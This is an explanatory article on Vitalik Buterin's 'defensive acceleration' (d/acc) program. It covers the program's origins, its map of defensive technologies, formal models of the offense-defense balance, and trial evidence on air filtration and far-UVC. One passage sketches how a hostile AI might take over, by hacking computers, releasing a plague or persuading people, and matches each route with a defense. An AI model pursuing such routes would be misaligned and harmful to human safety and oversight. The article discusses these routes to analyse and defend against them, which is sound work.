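# Defensive acceleration (d/acc) and the role it gives to AI

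## What is d/acc, and where did it come from?

d/acc, usually read as "defensive acceleration", is a program for deciding which technologies to speed up. It favors technologies that protect people from harm, on the condition that the protection does not hand more power to a central authority. Vitalik Buterin set it out in an essay of 27 November 2023. He is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers keep in common without a single operator. The program takes in vaccines and air filters, secure software, fact-checking systems and ways of living through a breakdown in supply chains. Much of the argument about it concerns AI, which Buterin treats both as the gravest danger ahead and as one of the means of defense.

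### The autumn of 2023

Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) replied to the "techno-optimist manifesto" that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published that October. The manifesto called for new enthusiasm about technology and for markets as the way to build it. Around the same time, a movement called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, was gaining followers for the similar view that technological progress brings enormous benefits, so people should speed it up in general.

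Buterin agreed with a good deal of this. He pointed to a century of rising life expectancy, in which even the world wars caused only dips, and he thought American drug regulators were far too slow. But he disagreed with the accelerationists about direction, arguing that the pursuit of profit would not find the right technologies by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He was also uneasy about e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons, because it seemed to him to depend on the dominant military power reliably being on the right side.

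The same month the essay was published, OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and failed. The board had authority over the business so that it could intervene if the pursuit of profit led the company to build something catastrophic. Buterin called this structure "an abject failure" in practice because five unaccountable people had acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves until the staff threatened to leave. He saw the same flaw in many plans to save the world, which give a small group extreme and opaque power and rely on the group to use it well.

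In the essay, Buterin argues against both those who would accelerate everything and those who would entrust dangerous technologies to a few. To challenge the second group, he cited polls he had run on three platforms. They asked whether people would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolized by one body with a ten-year head start, and he varied which body that was. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The samples were small and anyone who saw the question could answer, so the polls are better evidence about Buterin's audience than about the public.

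Two days after Buterin published the essay, Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that it brings together many ideas that people often take to be in tension. Roberts (2023) stressed in the Fortune article *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* that Buterin had endorsed much of Andreessen's manifesto while asking for more caution about AI. Buterin was plainly looking for allies. He told e/acc supporters that d/acc was a subspecies of their own view, described it to libertarians as a more pragmatic techno-libertarianism, and made similar appeals to public health advocates and blockchain developers.

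### What the "d" stands for

Buterin let the "d" in d/acc stand for several words: defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. A little over a year later, the follow-up *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) combined them in the phrase "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Defensive" refers to technologies that make harm easier to prevent relative to how easy it is to do. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. "Decentralized" rules out defenses that work only through one powerful operator, and "democratic" refers to leaving decisions with many people. Buterin holds that the two halves of the phrase support each other, because free societies last best where defense is easy.

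Buterin said that the "differential" part of d/acc was borrowed. The idea is called differential technology development in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He referred his readers to *Differential technology development* (2022), a paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, most of them at Oxford. Their model is climate policy, where governments reduced a risk by bringing low-emission technologies forward. For other risks, they likewise propose looking across a whole set of technologies, delaying or halting the ones that raise the risk, and advancing the ones that lower it, which may be defenses, safety features or safer substitutes.

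This can work only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are "sometimes viable". The subtitle of *Differential technology development* also became more modest, changing from "a responsible innovation principle" in the Oxford repository's listing to "an innovation governance consideration" in the later version.

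Buterin described d/acc as a re-branding of this idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values, but the two also differ in audience and emphasis. Sandbrink and colleagues wrote largely for the governments, philanthropists and companies that set research budgets and rules, while Buterin wrote for people who build things, and he thought "you should just stop" was a poor message for them. He also developed the older idea's call to advance some technologies much more fully than its call to slow others. The 2023 essay describes many technologies to advance, but by his own later account it had no specific strategy for slowing dangerous ones beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task).

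### The map of defenses

Buterin sorted defensive technology into four domains. He first separated the world of atoms from the world of bits. He then divided atoms by scale, into the large things people usually associate with defense and the very small things of biology. He divided bits by how hard it is to agree, in principle, on who the attacker is.

| Domain | What it protects against | Examples from the 2023 essay |
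|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defense | War, disaster, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for self-sufficient living |
| Biological defense | Natural and engineered disease | Air filtering, quickly made vaccines, early detection of outbreaks |
| Cyber defense | Digital attacks where people readily agree who the attacker is | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems, zero-knowledge proofs |
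| Info defense | Deception and manipulation, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, prediction markets |

A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you could prove that you are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen you are. Community Notes is the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve the corrections. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices serve as estimates of how likely the events are.

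In the physical domain, Buterin gave missile shields lower priority than ordinary resilience. He noted that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from disrupted supply chains, not from blast or radiation, and that the satellite network Starlink had done much to keep Ukraine online. Tools that help people get by without distant suppliers are also appealing because nobody can do much harm with them.

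The most original part of Buterin's map is the line between cyber defense, where people agree on who the attacker is, and info defense, where they may not. If a thief breaks into your digital wallet, everyone agrees who did wrong, and engineers can build protections. But if a post about an election misleads people, half the audience may think the fact-checker is the aggressor, so info defense has to rely more on the judgment of a large and varied group. Buterin allowed for cases in between, such as a wallet that warns its owner about a likely scam. What counts as a scam is more a matter of opinion than what counts as a break-in, but less so than a political controversy. He also admitted to some "shoehorning", since tools like pol.is, which finds points of agreement between opposing groups, help well-meaning people reach consensus rather than defend them against anyone. He called this democracy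 acceleration.

### What remains when one part is missing

The 2025 follow-up defines the program by subtraction. Buterin took away each of its commitments in turn and described the philosophy that was left.

Without its defensive part, d/acc would be a decentralized form of e/acc, in which people spread powerful technology widely and trust that no single group will end up ruling the rest. Buterin granted that this might avert a dictatorship, but he objected that where attacking is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe and of someone posing as everyone's protector and never giving up power. Spreading AI widely also does not, in itself, stop AI systems as a group from displacing people as a group.

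The second case is defense under central control. Buterin's extreme example is a hypothetical world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret in real time. His milder example is biotechnology, where companies keep their methods secret and resist public scrutiny. In both, whoever is in control may be the source of the danger. He pointed to Covid, where government-funded research may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization was years late in acknowledging that the virus was airborne, and mandates produced a lasting political backlash. The claim about the pandemic's origin is a conjecture, as he acknowledges by writing "may", and his argument doesn't depend on it.

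The alternative to acceleration is to try to slow technology down or shrink the economy. Buterin argued against this because growth has done so much good that delay would forgo large benefits, and because restraint is unstable, since whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing gets ahead. He conceded that restraint has sometimes lasted a long time, as with nuclear non-proliferation.

Buterin's last argument also applies to individual builders, though he did not take it that far. If those who hold back lose to those who do not, then a builder who turns down profitable but dangerous work loses ground too. Supporters of d/acc therefore have to explain why defensive projects will attract money and talent anyway, and Buterin tries to do so in much of his later writing on how to fund public goods.

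### Surviving and thriving

In 2025 Buterin conceded that the hopeful passages of his first essay had felt disconnected from its argument about defense. He added an axis to the map, from "survive" to "thrive", and claimed that in every domain the tools that help people survive are closely related to those that help them thrive. Solar panels and batteries keep a town running when the grid fails, and they also drive cheap, clean growth. Cryptography that keeps medical data private makes people more willing to share it with researchers. Community Notes and pol.is work on very similar principles, although Community Notes was designed for a hostile setting and pol.is for a friendlier one.

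Some of the pairs are better supported than others. Batteries clearly serve both purposes. Another of Buterin's examples links viruses that linger in the body after Covid to Alzheimer's disease, and then to aging itself, but he presented that link only as a conditional.

The "thrive" end also includes his long-term hope for superintelligence. People would start by using AI as a tool, then connect with it more closely through devices such as brain–computer interfaces, which link the nervous system directly to a machine. Eventually, humans and machines would together form a superintelligence.

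### AI as danger and as defense

Buterin regards AI as a new type of mind that may overtake human beings, rather than as another invention like the telephone or the printing press. He thinks it could cause human extinction, and he cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI would literally kill everyone at 5 to 10% on average. He also fears two outcomes in which people survive. They might live as the pets of superior machines, or a small elite might use AI to watch and govern a whole country, much as OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees.

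In 2025 Buterin listed ways a hostile AI might take over and matched each with a domain of d/acc: cyber defense if it hacks computers, biological defense if it releases a plague, and info defense if it wins by persuasion. AI would also help build these defenses. He also imagined a pandemic in 2042 that fizzles out within two months, mostly because of filtered air. AI assistants running on people's own devices steer them toward restaurants with safer air, and other assistants check the mathematical proofs that the system keeps health data private. The story is an illustration rather than evidence, but it gives AI a notably modest role.

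The term "AI" covers several kinds of system. A *narrow tool* is built for one kind of task, such as detecting outbreaks or designing proteins. A *general model* handles many kinds of task, such as a large language model that writes code, proofs and prose. An *agent* pursues a goal over many steps with little human input. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are published. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about six months, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

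These categories overlap. The same general model can answer a single question or run for days as an agent, and its developer can publish the weights or keep them secret. Buterin urges people to build AI as tools rather than highly autonomous agents. His distinction depends on how closely a person steers the system, not how many things it can do. Even a general model is a tool in his sense if a person constantly directs it, and he compares such a tool to a "mecha suit" for the mind.

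### From an essay to a contested label

In 2024 Buterin made the argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and the investor Entrepreneur First started a "def/acc" program for new companies. That November, the Ethereum conference Devcon held a full day on d/acc. The conference's summary of Buterin's short talk there, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), lists biological defense, physical resilience, crypto security and decentralized AI among the day's themes. Buterin published his follow-up essay on 5 January 2025.

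By April 2026 Buterin had debated Guillaume Verdon, who promotes e/acc under the pen name "Beff Jezos". The recording, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, appeared on a podcast from Andreessen's firm, and Society Speaks' *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) opened a public discussion of it on 10 April. In a speech in Singapore, which FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026) published in Chinese on 8 October, Buterin said AI was becoming both the greatest opportunity and the greatest risk. By early November, Dobler reported in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026), he thought trying to slow AI was hopeless and was warning against a kind of AI safety that protects only a few. On 28 November, Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) rejected a plan to let the more careful AI companies race ahead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* summarizes his alternative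 as a combination of public access to models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

Others now use Buterin's label in their own ways. The d/acc research group, an independent project, keeps all four readings of the "d" and sets out to question each. Some uses keep only one reading. The day after the 2025 essay appeared, ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) explained the term to crypto readers as "decentralized acceleration", leaving defense out of the name. Buterin complained about people who call themselves d/acc but describe their focus as "OFFENSE", and about a larger, milder group who are excited about decentralized AI but give defense too little thought. Under his definition, a project that spreads AI widely can count as d/acc only if it also makes people harder to harm.

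## How does the program reason about attack and defense?

d/acc rests on a claim about the *offense-defense balance*, which is how easy it is to do harm compared with preventing it, in a given domain and at a given level of technology. Buterin uses "attack" broadly, for anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel they have to react to. A flood of spam counts, and so does an invasion.

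### From easy defense to free government

The most direct benefit of easy defense is that fewer people die, less gets destroyed, and people waste less time on conflict. Easy defense also has a political benefit, because it lets a small community survive without submitting to a powerful protector. Where defense is hard, Buterin expects a war of all against all that ends when the strongest party takes over.

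Buterin also thinks that good defenses spare a society some difficult decisions about whom to punish. His view comes partly from his experience with Gitcoin Grants, which funds Ethereum projects through "quadratic funding", a formula that tops up private donations and favors projects with many donors. In the fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whose value people disagreed about. Donors could signal that a project was a public good but not that it was a public bad. Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that groups without a central authority handle rewards much better than penalties. Mob justice is the usual example of how group punishment goes wrong, and even very democratic organizations often leave decisions about punishment to a board.

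One way to avoid the problem is to tolerate offensive people as part of living in a free society. Where the harm is too great for that, defensive technology may help. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to violate privacy to pursue each hacker. If people have good tools for blocking accounts and spotting scams, they have less reason to fight over censorship. Fast vaccines reduce the pressure to go after people who spread disease. Buterin accepts that this approach has limits, since nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armor.

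The argument about policing is the strongest part of his case because it doesn't depend on any reading of history. But better defenses remove only one reason for surveillance and censorship, and a government that has other reasons can keep using them.

### Mountains, islands and steppes

Buterin bases the political claim mostly on geography. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its provinces and settles major questions by referendum, and many locals do not know who the president is. He credits its survival partly to excellent political strategy and partly to its mountains. Mountains also sheltered the stateless societies of Zomia, the upland region of Southeast Asia that James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*.

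The open Eurasian steppes are his opposite example. He told 80,000 Hours that life there bred a "kill or be killed" mindset, while a power protected by water, such as Britain, was more likely to value freedom and trade. This draws on the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between maritime and continental powers. He thinks the ideal place is easy to trade with and hard to invade.

These cases make the claim plausible, but they can't show that easy defense causes freedom, because Buterin picked them knowing how they had turned out. North Korea is also mostly mountains, but it is not free. Denmark is flat, and the German army overran it within hours in 1940, yet it is one of the freest countries today. Testing the claim would require measuring how hard many territories are to invade and checking whether the harder ones are freer after allowing for wealth, trade and neighbors, which Buterin does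 not attempt.

His examples also differ in important ways. In Scott's account, many of Zomia's people had gone to the hills to escape lowland states. If so, the causation is partly reversed, since the mountains attracted people who already wanted to live without rulers. The sea protected the British from invasion, but it also let their fleets reach other people's coasts, where the British ruled millions without consent.

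Buterin himself mentions the best counterexample, the medieval castle. In 2025 he wrote that he wants defense like Switzerland's or Zomia's, not like that of feudal lords and their castles. A castle is about as defensive as a technology can be, yet it helped a lord dominate the peasants outside the walls as well as hold out against a king. Buterin calls the tie between easy defense and liberal politics "inherent", but the castle suggests that it holds only when ordinary people control the defenses. The mountains of Switzerland and Zomia shelter everyone who lives there, while a technology protects whoever has it. The "decentralized" half of d/acc is therefore a separate requirement, which building defenses does not automatically meet.

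Even the link between easy defense and peace is disputed. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether technology, geography and human factors produce an offense-defense balance that substantially affects how likely and how severe wars are. The First World War is an awkward case for Buterin, because easy defense saves lives only if would-be attackers know about it and are deterred. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the European balance significantly toward defense. Many scholars think the European powers failed to recognize this, and so failed to foresee the grueling war of attrition that followed.

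Moving only partway toward a defensive advantage may also be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace while spending little on arms. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. States do worst in between, where they must arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are large. d/acc would shift the balance toward defense gradually, so if states started from a large offensive advantage, the early steps could leave them worse off. However, the model covers two rival states and has little bearing on criminals or on a lone person with a pathogen.

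### Which technologies count as defensive?

Buterin concedes that nobody will ever sort technologies cleanly into offensive, defensive and neutral, and that the same technology may play different roles over different time horizons. He counts nuclear weapons as favoring offense, and nuclear power as neutral between attack and defense but good for human flourishing. But he thinks "defensive" is still a meaningful category, just as freedom is a meaningful idea even though people argue about whether heavy taxes reduce it or increase it by paying for security.

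Nielsen expects the sorting to be harder than that, because most technologies are in some sense dual-use, able to both harm and protect. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. A simple rule that calls a technology offensive if one group can use it to kill people in another would wrongly include vaccines, because a group can kill people by withholding them. Nielsen finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though people who spread false information often sincerely believe they are helping their audience.

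ZN.UA's *The Shield Must Be Cheaper Than the Sword* (2026), a Ukrainian article broadly sympathetic to d/acc, gives a more concrete example from the war in Ukraine. The same recognition software guides an interceptor toward an incoming attack drone and a strike drone toward a column of vehicles. The difference is who presses the button and under what rules, so the article recommends that Ukrainian law regulate uses rather than technologies. It also raises the problem of who would separate defensive uses from offensive ones. If officials decide, they gain the kind of power that Buterin distrusts, and if the market decides, profit becomes the criterion.

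Garfinkel and Dafoe remove some of the difficulty by defining a balance only relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Under this definition, nobody can say whether drone software is defensive in general, but we can say whether it makes stopping a missile cheaper than sending one. ZN.UA gives the example of an interceptor that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a missile worth a million. But anyone who funds the software also funds its other uses. The safest choices for d/acc are things like air filters, which are almost useless to an attacker and fit Buterin's stated aim of building tools that work better for protection than for destruction.

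Weapons often fail that test, and Buterin mostly leaves them aside. He told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine, with almost no navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and he granted that it might be good if every island were impossible to attack. But, mentioning Gaza, he said that people who start building weapons because of Ukraine may see something completely different happen a year later.

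This is a reasonable worry, but acting on it excludes some of the clearest recent cases of cheap defense beating an expensive attack.

### Can one domain make up for another?

In the same interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, raised an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai that AI may speed up research in every direction at once, and that even one direction that favors attackers could be enough to destabilize the world or cause human extinction. Buterin replied that one such domain "isn't a failure condition", because domains that favor defense can compensate. He gave the example of the cannon, which made castles obsolete, but said it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than it did a thousand years ago.

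Whether one defense can make up for another depends on what the attacker needs to do. Computer security can protect a power grid from hackers but does not stop a pandemic, which takes defenses such as vaccines. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past computer defenses and, independently, a 10% chance of getting past biological ones. If either is enough, the attacker's total chance of success is 19%, and perfect computer security lowers it only to 10%. If the attacker needs both, perhaps because the plan involves breaking into a laboratory's computers to make a pathogen, the chance is 1%, and perfect computer security lowers it to zero.

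Some attacks have to pass through several domains, and good cybersecurity would stop any that depend on hacking. But someone who already has a pathogen may not need to hack anything. The cannon example does not help here, because cannons and castles belong to the same domain. Nuclear weapons also make it hard to argue that physical warfare has stayed balanced, at least when the attacker wants to destroy a country rather than occupy it.

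Buterin's stronger argument was that technology may eventually settle at a point that is reasonable for defenders, but the transition could be rough. Sudden jumps in technology upset arrangements that depended on old assumptions about what force could achieve, and opportunists take advantage.

### How the balance changes when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe, who were both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give a precise account of how a transition could be worse than the end state. They define F(A, D) as the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D, and ask how the balance between attack and defense *scales*, meaning how it changes as investments grow. Some earlier writers had treated the balance as a fixed ratio, such as 3:1 if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses. That implies that $6 million would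 be just enough to overcome $2 million, which need not be true.

A wall along half a border gives poor protection, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling its length to cover the whole border much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defense would have done notably better with twice the resources on both sides.

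Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion shows the same effect in numbers. The attacker might strike at any of 10 points, and at most one unit of force can usefully fit at each. An attacking force loses two units for every defending unit at that point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads out evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, 0.8 units break through. With two or three units each, 1.2 break through. With four each, 0.8 break through again, and with five each none do, because the defender is then strong enough at every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*, in which extra resources first help the attacker exploit gaps and later help the defender close them.

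In software, both sides search for flaws. A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. If a program has N flaws, and each side's effort is measured by the number it would expect to find, the expected number of zero-days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker gets 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort.

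Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds to some degree if it succeeds at any one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

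Missile defense probably fails the condition that the defender can cover every point. Suppose the defender launches one interceptor per missile, and each interceptor destroys its target 90% of the time. On average, one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and about 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. The defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Drones that hover and coordinate might do better.

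Pathogens and phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access, both matter a great deal to d/acc, but Garfinkel and Dafoe leave them to future work. Coverage is again the hard part of defending against pathogens. Wiblin suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that machines may be easier to defend than people, because engineers can change almost anything in a computer system but cannot rewrite the human body when someone finds a weakness in it. Buterin replied that attack and defense in biology both advance in large steps. Wastewater detectors tuned to Covid could more easily catch a modified version of it than an entirely new pathogen, but much better air purification would slow airborne diseases in general. In the model's terms, air purification would cover many points of attack at once.

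### A worked example

Buterin expects software security to eventually favor defenders. He asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine that everyone has an infinitely capable bug finder. Attackers would have it too, but developers would run it before releasing their code, leaving nothing to exploit. Until then, attackers could still do serious damage.

Take a program with N = 100 flaws. The attacker finds each flaw with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability d. The chance that any particular flaw is usable is a(1 − d), because the attacker must find it and the defender must have missed it. The chance that at least one usable flaw remains is

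1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

The average number of usable flaws is Na(1 − d), which matches the formula from Garfinkel and Dafoe. But an intruder may need only one flaw, and the chance that at least one remains changes quite differently from the average.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Fixes never installed | Chance that a usable flaw remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 9.5% |
| 1% | None | 63% |
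| 50% | None | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | None | 63% |
| 99.9% | None | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 | Nearly 100% |

Both sides could improve from finding 5% of the flaws to finding 95% of them, and the attacker would still have a better than 99% chance of finding a way in. Defenders win only when both sides find nearly all the flaws and people install the fixes. If one fix in ten is never installed, almost all the benefit of a near-perfect bug finder disappears.

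The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, that every flaw is equally easy to find and equally useful, that no new flaws appear, and that each fix arrives before the attacker strikes. Some of these assumptions understate the defender's chances. Two sides with similar tools may well find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors defense. Systems with several layers of protection can also survive a single flaw. But programmers keep introducing new flaws, and attackers can act before a fix arrives.

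For these reasons, Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated bug finding ambiguous. In the long run, they thought it would decisively favor defense if defenders could find "significant majorities" of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. That is sensible if the number of zero-days is what matters, but finding a significant majority is far from sufficient if an attacker needs only one flaw.

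### Has the balance ever changed much?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that new technology usually changes the balance between attack and defense by much. He points out that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per person varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to nuclear weapons. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers have to protect their own secrets, so a technology that makes attack easier may do little to change who has power.

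This is a useful check on predictions of upheaval, but war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense because they also depend on diplomacy, how often leaders choose to fight, and how much people spend to protect themselves. Tabarrok notes that the American military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020. The apparent stability may exist partly because defenders kept paying for it, which is close to Buterin's view that progress on such problems takes deliberate effort.

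A long period of stability could also come before a sharp change. In the worked example, the attacker's chance of success hardly changes while both sides get enormously better at finding flaws, then falls quickly. Tabarrok accepts that AI might bring threshold effects like this, but he wants a lot of evidence before he believes it. His explanation for the stability also fits states and criminal groups better than someone who wants to release a plague and has nothing to protect.

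### Speed, cost and the single catastrophe

Whether a defense works depends heavily on how fast it reaches the people who need it. Suppose the defender in the worked example has a new tool that finds and fixes 90% of flaws, while the attacker still finds only 1%. The chance that a usable flaw remains is 9.5%. Once the attacker has an equally good tool, that chance rises to nearly 100%. A head start is therefore very valuable, but defenders have to use it to fix flaws before it runs out, and then keep improving.

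The cost of each attack matters because it affects how many attacks there will be. If a defense stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is only about 1% with ten attempts, but 63% with 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI and robotics to increase the number of attacks, because an extra copy of a program often costs very little and drones may become cheap enough to use in huge numbers. Defenders can respond by making each attempt more expensive, or by making their own response cheaper than the attack, as with the interceptor drone.

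Whether those odds are acceptable depends on how much damage one successful attack would do. A bank can survive some fraud and learn from it. Nielsen thinks societies have dealt with problems such as acid rain and the ozone hole similarly, through a feedback loop in which worse threats bring stronger responses. d/acc can strengthen that loop, but the loop works only if people survive the first failure.

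Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make once people knew how. If no such recipes exist, he finds d/acc very sensible. If they do, he considers it a good start that misses a core long-run problem, because the only sensible policy may be to avoid learning the recipes. People would then have to hold back some kinds of research as well as build defenses faster.

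## Which biological and physical defenses depend on AI?

A recipe for ruin might produce an engineered plague, and Buterin lists more defenses against disease than against any other physical threat. He expects more pandemics because cities are growing denser, people fly more, and factory farms breed new strains of influenza. Laboratories also leak, and better tools for genetic engineering make it easier to create a deadly virus on purpose. He worries that someone could release one and no one could tell who made it.

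He models the response on 19th-century water engineering, which defeated cholera by making the water supply safe. He similarly wants buildings where airborne diseases spread poorly, along with cheap tests, early warnings and vaccines that local laboratories can make within a month. Very little of this needs AI. The main exceptions are systems that look for outbreaks in public reports, tools for designing proteins, and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

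### Cleaner air

When infected people breathe, talk or cough, they release particles that carry virus. Large particles soon land on a surface or on someone nearby, while small ones can float for hours and infect people across the room. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air. Filtration blows indoor air through a dense mesh, and a high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter catches nearly all the particles. Engineers measure both in air changes per hour, the volume of clean air supplied in an hour divided by the volume of the room. The equipment is a fan and a filter, and it doesn't use AI.

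Filters clearly remove viruses from the air, but it is much harder to show that people then fall ill less often. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (2026), Hay, Brierley and colleagues randomly assigned 91 English care homes to portable filters or their usual precautions. Staff recorded the symptoms of 1,158 residents over a winter. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and communal rooms averaged 0.99 respiratory infections, and the others averaged 1.04. After adjustment, the infection rate was 8% lower with filters, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 36% lower to 33% higher.

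This rules out the halving of infections that the trial was designed to detect, but not a reduction of a quarter, which would still be useful. The filters were also weak. Each bedroom unit supplied only 60 cubic meters of clean air an hour, to keep noise down. In a 36-cubic-meter bedroom, that is 1.7 air changes an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends at least five. Hay and colleagues add that residents may catch most of their infections by touch or at close range, which a filter across the room does little to prevent.

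*Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* (Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues, 2025) measured viruses directly in the air of 200 classrooms in the northeastern United States. Each classroom had four purifiers, some of which had no filter inside. At least one virus turned up in 98.5% of the air samples. Working filters halved the estimated odds of high viral exposure, but the confidence interval ran from a 92% reduction to a more than threefold increase. The purifiers should have added about 2.9 air changes an hour, according to their specifications, to the 3.3 that a typical room already had. That would lower airborne virus levels by about 47% if the air mixed perfectly. The measured result is consistent with this estimate, but also with no effect.

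*The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality* (Lau, Bovaird and Nosham, 2026) reports a larger randomized trial in 317 Nebraska classrooms. The filters cut particle pollution. Absences due to illness fell in autumn and spring, but little in winter. Attendance and test scores rose slightly from the year before, but they rose equally in classrooms whose purifiers had no filter. In a more encouraging trial in 95 Italian classrooms, purifiers reduced pollution by 28% and absences by 11%, according to the review *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*.

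Trials like these may understate the effect of cleaning the air everywhere, because a child in a filtered classroom still shares a bus, a lunchroom and a home with other people. This possibility is a reason to test whole schools or towns, but it isn't evidence that the larger effect exists.

Ultraviolet light offers stronger protection than filters because it inactivates viruses instead of trapping them. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so engineers put them inside ducts or aim them above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometers. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* explains that it barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes, so the lamps can shine on a room full of people and clean the air between two people who are talking. In one study that *Exploring far-UVC* cites, far-UVC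 was equivalent to 184 air changes an hour, compared with the 20 that hospital operating rooms need.

The evidence from occupied buildings is much weaker. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested conventional lamps in the communal areas of four Australian care homes, switching them on and off in turn over 110 weeks. Infections were 9% lower with the lamps on, with a confidence interval from 23% lower to 9% higher. A separate analysis of the trend over time found 12.2% fewer infections a week, which was statistically significant. But the researchers added this analysis after the pandemic had forced them to extend the study, so it deserves less weight.

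*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents. The home with far-UVC lamps in its common rooms had 88% fewer hospital-treated infections than the ten homes without lamps. But the home that also had lamps in residents' bedrooms had only 31% fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With just one home in each lamp group and no random assignment, other differences between the homes could explain the results. The count also included urinary infections, which cleaner air would do little to prevent, and one of the researchers works for the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

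A French trial has a much better design. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes 848 ultraviolet devices in 12 nursing homes. Some have a hidden filter that blocks the light, so staff and residents can't tell which devices work. The last test period was due to end in April 2026.

Safety also needs more study. Slides hosted by the FDA, the American drug regulator, cite a Japanese study of far-UVC in a medical exam room that found no long-term harm to eyes. But ultraviolet light can set off reactions that form ozone and fine particles. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) investigates this effect in a small conference room.

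None of this depends on AI. The Danish team used ordinary lighting-design software to position its lamps. Sun and colleagues used machine learning, but only to look for classroom features associated with high viral exposure.

### Masks and personal tests

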